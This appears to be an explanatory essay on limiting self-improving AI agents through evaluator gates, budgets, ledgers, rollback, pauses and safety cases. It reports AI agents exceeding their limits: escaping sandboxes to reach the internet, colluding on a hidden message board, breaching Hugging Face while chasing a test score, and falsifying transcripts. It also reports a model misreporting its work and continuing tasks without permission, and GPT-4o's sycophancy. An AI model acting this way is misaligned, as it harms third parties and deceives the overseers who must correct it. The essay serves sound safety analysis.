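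The clearest benefit is in tasks without an answer key. Four automated reviewers accepted an average of 38.8 percent of papers from the Red Queen writer, compared with 21.8 percent from a writer trained with a fixed reviewer at similar cost. One of the four came from the Red Queen search itself, but the increase also appeared with the other three. No human experts judged the papers, so the result shows that the writer's papers did better with a wider range of automated reviewers.

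### Has the fixed objective only moved up a level?

A gate can, to a large extent, keep accepting improvements without accepting a harmful one. Evaluators still compete on one fixed test, although agents no longer do. If the system compares evaluators exactly on an anchor of 100 equally weighted cases, each replacement has to get at least one more case right, so there can be at most 100 replacements, however long the agents continue competing.

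The system can also overfit to the anchor. If 20 reviewers are each right 84 percent of the time, the best score among them on 100 cases will probably be about 7 points too high by luck. The cautious estimate does not correct for choosing the best of many candidates, and the system has no error budget for replacements. Iacob and colleagues prove that replacements raise the score on the anchor, but not that the replacements are better at judging new work.

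Moving the fixed test up a level still has advantages. It is often easier to collect examples of good and bad judgments than to write a test for good work. The agents are also further from the anchor, because a paper-writing program is judged by a reviewer that did well on the anchor, while the program itself is never tested on it.

But the reviewer then has to judge papers unlike those in the anchor. Reviewers from the search with a fixed evaluator accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30 percent of each kind. It judged 80 percent of the human-written papers correctly, down from 84 percent before this step. The best reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search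 judged 88 percent of them correctly.

Equal acceptance rates would be correct only if the AI-written papers were as good as the human ones. Nobody had labelled the AI-written papers, so the extra reward introduced a new assumption about what a good reviewer does, which the anchor could not test. It also weakened the guarantee because part of the evaluators' own test now changes between epochs.

Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a biased anchor can let evaluators drift, and that even a good one limits them to what it can measure. People can add new cases as agents produce new kinds of work, but this changes the test and invalidates earlier comparisons between evaluators. The theorems of Moser and colleagues do not apply to a gate that consults people, because a person is not a program that must always finish with an answer. But people are slow, and a proposer can learn to exploit their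 mistakes too.

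## What do budgets and rollback limit, and what do they leave open?

Since any gate may eventually let a harmful change through, engineers also need ways to limit the damage. A budget caps what a loop can do before anyone notices a problem, and rollback removes the harmful change once someone notices it.

### Kinds of budget

In late 2025, two AI agents in a research system got stuck asking each other for clarification. They ran for eleven days, until the engineers who had deployed them received a $47,000 bill. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) uses this case to argue that agents need explicit limits. A cap on steps, time or money would have stopped this loop, but preventing other harms requires different caps.

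| Budget on | Harm it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Cost and scale of a search | What the search finds |
| Steps | Endless retries and loops | Harm done in a single step |
| Time | How long a fault can continue | How much happens per hour |
| Number of copies | Many agents acting at once | What each copy may do |
| Outside actions | Unauthorized payments, deletions and messages | Misuse of the actions it allows |

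These limits work only if the agent can't change them. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) is an untested design proposal that puts limits on compute, time, network use and spending in a separate system the agent can't modify. Under this design, agents may create other agents automatically only within a quota, and new agents stay in quarantine until someone activates them.

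Telling a language model how much of its budget remains helps, but models often exceed tight limits anyway. Ye and Tan therefore add an external monitor that can stop an agent between actions. The monitor cannot stop a single model call that uses too many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), because the count is known only after the call ends. In one of their trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it.

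*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) reduces this risk by reserving the estimated maximum cost of each call in advance and refusing any call that might exceed the budget. The default estimates are cautious, so the system reserves four to six times what it spends. The method also gives no firm guarantee for models whose hidden reasoning is billed, since the usual limit on answer length doesn't cover that reasoning.

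### Effort and achievement

A compute budget limits how much compute a loop can use, but not how much the loop can achieve with it. If better methods halve the compute needed for a task every year, then after three years the same budget of 100 units will be enough for work that would have taken 800 units at the start.

Even at a single point in time, effort can be a poor guide to achievement. Ye and Tan had one agent write code and another test it on 70 programming problems. The agents had either 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision per problem, or six rounds and no token limit.

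| | Average tokens used | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| With limits | 3,461 | 37 of 70 |
| Without limits | 34,606 | 42 of 70 |

The limits cut token use by 90 percent, and the difference of five problems could be due to chance. The average limited run used only 7 percent of its token budget, so the cap on rounds and the reminders about remaining resources probably mattered more than the cap on tokens. Effort did seem to matter in another of their experiments, where allowing more reasoning and more time raised the success rate on 50 logic puzzles from 70 to 86 percent.

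A small compute budget can be enough to do serious harm in an adversarial contest. Some of the Go attackers won most of their games after training with a small fraction of their opponents' computing power. Engineers who use a compute budget to limit what a system can do therefore need to lower it as methods improve. Better methods do less to weaken a limit on outside actions. An agent limited to ten emails an hour cannot send more by becoming more efficient, though it may write more persuasive ones.

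### Budgets and copies

A limit on each agent does not limit the total if agents can create more agents. Suppose an agent may make 100 calls to a model and starts three more agents, each with a fresh budget of 100, and each of those does the same. After five further generations, there are

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 agents,

which can make 36,400 calls between them. Another five generations would raise the total to almost 8.9 million. If all the agents share the original budget, the total is still 100.

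In Ye and Tan's version of this rule, the budgets an agent hands out may not add up to more than its own. They suggest holding back 10 to 15 percent for coordination and returning whatever an agent does not use to a shared pool. In 50 trials with three agents each, the allocations never broke the rule. But in one of these trials, the agent that used 56,000 tokens exceeded its budget by 40 percent, even though the allocations followed the rule.

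Sharing a budget also requires careful accounting. If ten calls remain and three agents check the balance at the same moment, each sees ten and may use all ten, for a total of thirty. In Khan's tests, parallel agents that shared a budget without coordinating exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. Three versions with proper accounting never exceeded it in 30 runs each. One of these used an ordinary counter with a lock, which lets only one agent update the balance at a time.

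Khan's own version uses Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects code in which an agent copies a budget or spends it after giving it away. This protects against programmers forgetting the lock. Khan also collected 63 confirmed budget overruns across 21 agent projects. They come from public bug reports, so they show that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

### Copying, replacement and rollback under one ledger

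Agents that rewrite their own code create another problem, because each new version may inherit the old one's authority. Suppose an agent with a budget of 100 units produces two new versions of itself. If each passes a safety check and receives the original budget, together they can spend 200 units.

Permissions can combine in a similar way. If one version is allowed to read private data and another is allowed to send messages outside the company, the two together can leak data, although nobody authorized either to do so. Zhu and Wang (2026) conclude in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* that checking each new version separately is not enough.

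In their design, an external ledger holds the budgets and permissions of all versions. Every protected outside action has to pass a check against the ledger, which works as follows:

- **Copying:** the ledger retires the original and divides its unspent budget among the copies in a single step. In the version they built, only one copy can receive any given permission.
- **Replacement:** the ledger retires the old version and activates the new one in a single step, so the two can never act at the same time.
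- **Revocation:** withdrawing an ancestor's authority blocks all of its descendants. A copy that was offline and never heard about the withdrawal fails the check the next time it tries to act.
- **Rollback:** old code returns as a new version with a new serial number, and needs fresh approval. It cannot reuse old permissions or recover a spent budget.

In one test, an agent had used 90 of its 100 tokens, and its successor could use only the remaining 10. The same rule applies when the successor is a restored older version. If rollback reset the count, an agent could use 90 tokens, return to an earlier version, use another 90, and repeat this without limit.

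Zhu and Wang prove that these rules hold if every protected action passes through the check and nobody can tamper with the ledger. The ledger relies solely on approval from an evaluator outside the agent's control to establish whether a new version is good, so a harmful version that the evaluator wrongly approves still receives its share of authority.

Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 32 scenarios, and it correctly allowed 14 and refused 18. A simpler rule that checked each new version separately got 29 right, but missed a copied budget and two cases of improperly inherited authority. The prototype also recovered from 16 deliberate crashes during a replacement, each time with exactly one version active. Zhu and Wang chose the scenarios and the correct answers themselves, so these results mainly show that the program follows its own rules. They have not tested it in a deployed system.

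Their design does not allow two versions to merge. Yang's proposal allows this, but the merged agent starts with only the permissions that both parents had and the owner approves.

### Budgeting the risk of disaster

Software can count calls and dollars, but people may most want to limit the chance of a disaster. Molly Wang (2026), whose work Zhu and Wang cite, proposes a budget for that chance in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*.

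Suppose the risk budget is a 1 percent probability of disaster. Agents can work and create other agents freely inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where external controls make the disaster impossible. This uses compute but none of the risk budget. When an agent asks for the power to do something irreversible, a controller deducts an upper bound on the probability that granting the request will cause a disaster. If that bound is 0.1 percent for each request, the controller can approve ten.

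As with an error budget, this keeps the chance that any approved request causes a disaster to at most 1 percent, even if the failures are related and no matter how many agents are in the sandbox.

The difficulty is estimating the 0.1 percent. Suppose half of all requests are harmless and half carry a risk of 0.2 percent, so the average is 0.1 percent. If the agents tend to pass on the dangerous requests, each approval may carry a risk of 0.2 percent, and ten approvals a total risk of up to 2 percent. The estimate must therefore account for how the agents chose the request. Wang acknowledges that a score from a trained monitor does not meet this condition by itself, and tests the proposal only in simulations.

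Wang also uses a simplified model to study agents that pass on the power to act without a shared budget. Each authorized agent creates helpers in the sandbox and authorizes some of them, and each authorized agent has the same small, independent chance of causing a disaster. Like Richardson's arms race, the model has a threshold at one, which here is the average number of helpers that each authorized agent authorizes.

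Suppose each authorized agent creates ten helpers, and each helper has a 5 percent chance of being authorized. Each authorized agent then creates 0.5 authorized helpers on average, so the chain soon dies out. The chain contains two authorized agents on average, including the first, so the total risk is about twice the risk from one agent.

If the chance is 20 percent, each agent produces two new agents on average, and the chain has an 84 percent probability of never dying out. An endless chain eventually causes a disaster however small the risk from each agent, so making the agents safer cannot reduce the total risk below 84 percent. When the average is exactly one, making each agent a hundred times safer reduces the total risk only about tenfold.

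Real chains eventually end, so disaster isn't certain, but they can grow very large first. If the model is right, engineers can allow many helpers as long as they give few of them the power to do irreversible things.

### How rollback works

Rollback takes four steps:

1. **Save:** before each change, store the working version and everything it depends on, such as its instructions, tools and memory, where the agent cannot alter them.
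2. **Detect:** notice the harm and trace it to the change.
3. **Restore:** put the saved version back into use.
4. **Revoke:** withdraw the permissions and passwords of the harmful version and any copies it made.

Without revocation, a copy of the harmful version could keep working after the original is gone. Rollback also requires a sound saved version. If a fault built up over many small updates, the most recent saved version probably contains it too, so engineers need to keep older ones. Yang's release gate blocks any change that engineers couldn't roll back.

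Even a perfect rollback cannot restore everything:

- **Outside effects:** as Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, point out, restoring an agent recovers its local state but does not undo its actions on outside services, and can lead it to repeat them. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a recovery system that addresses the repetition by giving the restored agent a stored response instead of letting it redo a completed action.
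- **Released information:** a company can make a leaked password useless by changing it, but cannot make people forget a leaked medical record.
- **Spent resources:** the money, computing time and working hours are gone.
- **A rival's gains:** a filter company can withdraw a faulty update, but spammers keep the money they made and anything they learned while it was running.

### The GPT-4o reversal

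In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, because the new version was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* called it "overly flattering or agreeable". A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. It gives the following timeline:

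| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete |
| Sunday, April 27 | The problem is clear, and OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce it |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI begins a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |

About five days passed between the start of the release and the end of the rollback. Most of the delay came from detecting the problem, since OpenAI already had a working earlier version. Restoring that version still took a day because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults across such a large service.

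The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as tailoring their answers to "exploit quirks in the human evaluators". A model that learns to please users will also do well in a trial that measures whether users are pleased, so training can teach a model to beat the gate.

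The trial with a small group worked as a budget because it limited how many people could be harmed before the full release. The trial measured approval, which the fault increased, so it did not trigger a rollback. The eventual rollback removed the faulty model but could not undo anything people had done on its advice.

### Capping or resetting one side of a race

Richardson's equations can illustrate what budgets and rollback do when only one side uses them. In the earlier runaway example, with reaction coefficients of 1.5 and costs and grievances of 1, each side's arms grow at the rate

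1.5 × (rival's arms) − (own arms) + 1.

Suppose one side caps its arms at 10. Once it reaches the cap, its rival's growth rate is 15 − (rival's own arms) + 1, which falls to zero when the rival has 16. A cap on one side therefore ends the runaway but leaves that side behind, with 10 against its rival's 16.

The capped side will be tempted to catch up. If it raises its cap to 16, the rival settles at 25, and if it then raises its cap to 25, the rival settles at 38.5. The race continues as long as the cap keeps following the rival. It also continues under a cap on spending if each dollar buys more and more arms. If the same spending bought 20 units instead of 10, the rival would settle at 31.

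A reset has a weaker effect. Suppose each side has 10 units and is growing at a rate of 6, and one side goes back to 5 units. Its growth rate rises to 15 − 5 + 1 = 11, because it has less to maintain but faces the same rival. The rival faces fewer arms and briefly cuts its own at a rate of 1.5, but the total still grows. After about half a unit of time, the two sides again have 20 units between them, and the race continues as before.

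Even if both sides' arms were reset to zero, each side would be back at 10 after about 3.6 units of time, because the reset would not change how strongly each side reacts to the other. Similarly, rolling back a bad update can repair one side's mistake without removing the pressure that led to it.

### Why the tools need one another

Suppose an agent can make 20 payments an hour of up to $50 each. A fault can then cost at most $1,000 an hour. If people need three hours to detect the fault and one hour to remove it, the maximum loss is $4,000. Halving either the payment limit or the total delay would halve that maximum.

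The hourly limit alone is not enough, because an undetected fault could cost $1,000 every hour for months. A gate has to keep testing the agent after release and trigger a rollback when a test fails. Without rollback, engineers who learned of the fault from a failed test would have to either build a replacement while the losses continued or shut down an agent that its users might depend on.

Budgets and rollback work best when the harm is reversible. If a bank can recover mistaken payments, its engineers can set a generous limit and accept occasional rollbacks. But if an agent can publish private records, a single mistake may be too many, because rollback can't undo the disclosure. The budget for such actions should be zero until a gate has approved the specific request.

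## Do the limits hold outside the laboratory, where rivals keep moving?

Automated traders race each other in stock markets, and economists have measured the cost. When a share's price changes in one place, offers elsewhere to buy or sell at the old price are briefly out of date. Trading firms' computers rush to accept those offers, and the firms that made them rush to cancel. Economists call this latency arbitrage, after latency, the delay before a computer responds.

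Ordinary market records list only successful orders, so they omit the losing orders needed to identify races between traders. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) used nine weeks of London Stock Exchange message data from 2015, which also include failed attempts to trade or cancel. It found about one race per minute for each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. They accounted for about a fifth of all trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of the wins and losses.

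The average race is worth only about half a tick, the smallest step by which a price can move, but there are so many races that Aquilina and colleagues put the total at stake in the world's stock markets at around $5 billion a year, or roughly $50 per million dollars of shares traded. They extrapolated the global figure from a few weeks of data from one exchange, and it excludes what firms spend to win the races.

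### Why traders never become fast enough

A stock exchange handles messages in the order they arrive, so the first firm gets the whole prize even if it is ahead by only a billionth of a second. If every firm halves its delay, the same firm wins the same amount, but a firm that keeps its old speed while its rivals get faster starts to lose. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* describes how firms therefore pay for early price data and put their computers next to the exchange's own.

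The speed of light sets a minimum delay, but firms close to that minimum can still compete over smaller and smaller differences. In a 2015 paper, Budish, Cramton and Shim studied price gaps between a futures contract in Chicago and a matching fund in New York. The typical gap lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011, while the profit from each one hardly changed. Firms won't keep paying more for speed than they can earn from it, so spending can level off while speed keeps rising.

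A circuit breaker halts trading on an exchange when prices move too far. In the United States, at most times of the trading day, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 index stops the market for 15 minutes. This is a kind of budget, since it limits how far prices can move before people have time to think. It doesn't stop traders from racing each other, because the trader whose order arrives first still takes the whole prize when trading reopens.

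A batch auction removes most of the reward for being slightly faster. The exchange collects orders for a fixed interval, then executes them together at a single price. Suppose the interval is a tenth of a second and one firm is 10 millionths of a second faster than another. The faster firm gains from its speed only if news arrives so late in the interval that it can meet the deadline and its rival can't. That happens one time in 10,000. The rest of the time, both orders land in the same batch and the firms have to compete on price.

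Aquilina and colleagues estimate that market designs without latency arbitrage would cut the market's cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17 percent. They calculated this from data on continuous trading rather than by testing batch auctions, and firms might behave differently under the new rules.

No trading firm could get this benefit alone, because a firm that voluntarily waited a tenth of a second would lose almost every race. The exchange can impose the wait on everyone, though an exchange that rents out space beside its computers may not want to. AI developers have no equivalent authority over them, so each has mostly had to set its own limits.

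### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a software weakness to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to find out what the models could do.

Each agent worked in a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had disabled internet access and intended the agents to work separately. But the sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software, and that service could reach the internet. Agents found flaws in it that let them leave messages for one another and get online.

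| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During a training run, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a file |
| Late May | An agent reaches the internet, and an internal team notices both the messages and the forbidden access |
| July 4 to 8 | Heavy agent activity crashes the shared service, and security staff rebuild it |
| July 8 | Agents get back online and set up a new message board |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
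| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 19 to 20 | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and investigators connect them to Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's alert came more than seven weeks after an agent first reached the internet.

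The July rebuild worked like a rollback. Staff restored a clean service, removed exposed credentials and unintentionally wiped the message board. They then restarted the tests with the same models, and the agents found new routes almost immediately. The responders did not know the message board existed, so they repaired the crash without addressing its cause.

OpenAI invited three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. The attack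 seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

The agents were pursuing a test score. They were not training against Hugging Face, and Hugging Face was not improving by beating them, so this was not co-evolution. The incident is evidence about the bounds, but not about whether adversarial self-improvement escalates.

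Limits on individual agents did not limit the group, because agents on the message board pooled their discoveries and computing power. Copies with separate budgets can likewise use far more together than anyone intended. The need for permission also failed as a limit. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted the word "GO", which it took as authorization. Other agents refused to take part, but several hundred were willing, which was enough to proceed without the others.

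OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning), but had not switched them on for these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI refined its monitoring knowing about this incident, and detecting an unfamiliar one would be harder. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts. About 7 percent of the transcripts the researchers assessed contained small falsifications.

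The outside investigation was also limited. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, focused on one week of activity, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the researchers say it removed nothing important without a note in the text.

After tracing the attack, OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs, locked away the model mainly responsible, and paused its most advanced models wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the research jobs one at a time to decide which could restart.

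### Thresholds and pauses

Developers' safety rules combine gates and budgets. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds. Unlike passing a gate in a self-improving agent, reaching one of these thresholds shows that a model may be dangerous, and it leads to stricter conditions rather than automatic adoption or rejection. On August 7, OpenAI decided that its unreleased model Astra might have reached Critical, the highest threshold for cyberattacks, and then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

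OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause on August 18. For the latest models meant for release, the pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold. It restarted that run on August 28, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

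Under an emergency rule in the same announcement, the monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In May and June, by contrast, work had continued despite uncertainty. The rule gives no protection against behaviour that the monitors miss. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

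These measures did not prevent another escape. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI had said in August that it had only begun to implement its new security requirements, so the gap may have been in a part of the system they did not yet cover. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models.

That pause ended on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of what it did before resuming. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, using previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened the network and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It said it had found no route to the internet that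 agents could trivially exploit while hiding from the monitors.

The word "trivially" leaves open the possibility of a more difficult route. As with the tests on Go programs, the result also depends on how good the attackers were, so OpenAI has to repeat the exercise as its models improve. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company does this continuously with its strongest models, and that it now trains frontier models with no live internet access, which amounts to a budget of zero for that kind of outside action.

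OpenAI set the conditions for restarting training and judged whether it had met them, while outsiders had a smaller role. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research found several further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

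### A safety case before each training run

During the September pause, OpenAI proposed a gate that would come earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that these should ideally become full safety cases. A safety case, already used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity's risks are acceptable.

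According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, the proposal gives several senior leaders a veto each. The executives who lead a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, and a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. Developers would also track where they had used a model to generate data or grade other models, so that they could remove its influence if the model later proved to be misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals they did not intend. Without that record, rolling back the model would leave its effects in everything trained on its output.

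The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines call for transcripts that agents cannot alter, which would address the falsified records from July. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft. Aircraft engineers can draw on long experience of how parts fail, but each new model may have abilities that its predecessors lacked.

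The veto could still be useful even though everyone holding it would work for the company that wants to train the model. In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done, and it continued tasks without asking permission. OpenAI rejected a finished product at some expense, though it planned to train the same base model further. By November the company said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage.

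### How competition weakens a gate

A company has more reason to overrule its own gate when a rival is close. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a reprinted New York Times report, describes how two OpenAI employees emailed executives months before the July attack to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The employees say executives told them the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company takes security reports seriously but recognizes that it needs to move faster on security.

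In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs. Semafor reported that the company dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The reasoning is understandable, since a developer that stops while level with its rivals soon falls behind. But the condition means that no developer has to pause when the race is close, which is when a pause is most needed. Suppose a significant lead means three months and two developers are one month apart. Under the rule, neither has to pause. A developer that wants to be able to pause must first pull further ahead, which gives it a reason to speed up. Since each can only guess at what the other has not yet released, both may believe they are behind.

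Proposals for joint limits are meant to remove this problem. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination on the pace of progress and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accept such evaluators without waiting for other companies. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

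The METR and Redwood reviews suggest that such evaluators can find things a company has missed, but they depend on being invited. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents affected some of their judgment calls. An evaluator with a legal right of entry would worry less about losing future invitations.

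On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The voluntary accord has no legal force, so a company under enough pressure could drop it. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

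OpenAI went further on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5.

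Rivals could compare their models' perplexity if they used the same text and units, but perplexity is an incomplete measure of danger. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text, and OpenAI traces part of the July behaviour to that stage of training. A developer held to a perplexity limit would therefore have good reason to focus on reinforcement learning. OpenAI does propose using other tests alongside perplexity, and developers would probably have to rely mainly on those tests to judge danger.

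### Whether to stop alone

People who oppose unilateral limits argue that such limits give the lead to developers who don't adopt them. A cautious developer might then have less influence over the technology's development, and the world would get the same systems from a less careful one. OpenAI says that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. In the simple arms race model, too, capping one side leaves it behind.

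How far a developer falls behind depends on how long the limit lasts. An 11-day pause delays a developer by about 11 days, plus the disruption of stopping and restarting, which matters little if its lead is several months. An indefinite pause would eventually erase any lead. The objection is therefore much stronger against a permanent one-sided limit than against the pauses OpenAI has made.

Supporters of acting alone reply that a pause improves safety immediately and may persuade others to follow. There is some evidence for the first claim. OpenAI's tests during the September pause exposed ways out of its sandboxes, and the wider exercise also benefited outsiders by finding a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other organizations use. There is less evidence that others would follow. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators is an example of one company following another,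 but admitting evaluators is a smaller sacrifice than stopping work.

Mowshowitz suggested a way to test whether restraint spreads. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, he proposed that Anthropic, which he thought was ahead, hold back its next high-end models until the end of the year unless OpenAI released an upgrade or someone else caught up. The promise would lapse as soon as Anthropic's lead was in danger, so Anthropic would give up little, and the promise would be weakest when the two companies were level.

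Others doubt that AI is improving fast enough to need such limits. They cite work by Cunningham and colleagues from September 2026 as evidence that feedback in AI research is not yet self-sustaining. OpenAI agrees that the extreme case, fully autonomous self-improvement, "is not happening today", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

Suppose an advance worth one month of progress speeds up research enough to produce another *r* months' worth, which in turn produces *r*², and so on. As in Richardson's arms race, the effect dies out if *r* is below one, and otherwise it is self-sustaining. When it dies out, the total is 1/(1 − *r*) months. An advance is then eventually worth twice as much as it would be alone if *r* is 0.5, and five times as much if *r* is 0.8, even though the feedback is not self-sustaining in either case.

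So progress can be very fast even with feedback below the threshold, and a modest rise in *r* could push feedback above it. The doubters have a stronger case against claims that a runaway has already begun than against preparing for one. Mowshowitz describes a September paper, with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and elsewhere, which warns that automated AI research may be close and asks governments to find out quickly how far it has gone.

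Slow feedback would weaken the case for limiting the pace of research, but not the case for containment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without improving themselves. They had impossible tasks, a lot of computing time and a shared service that nobody was watching closely enough.
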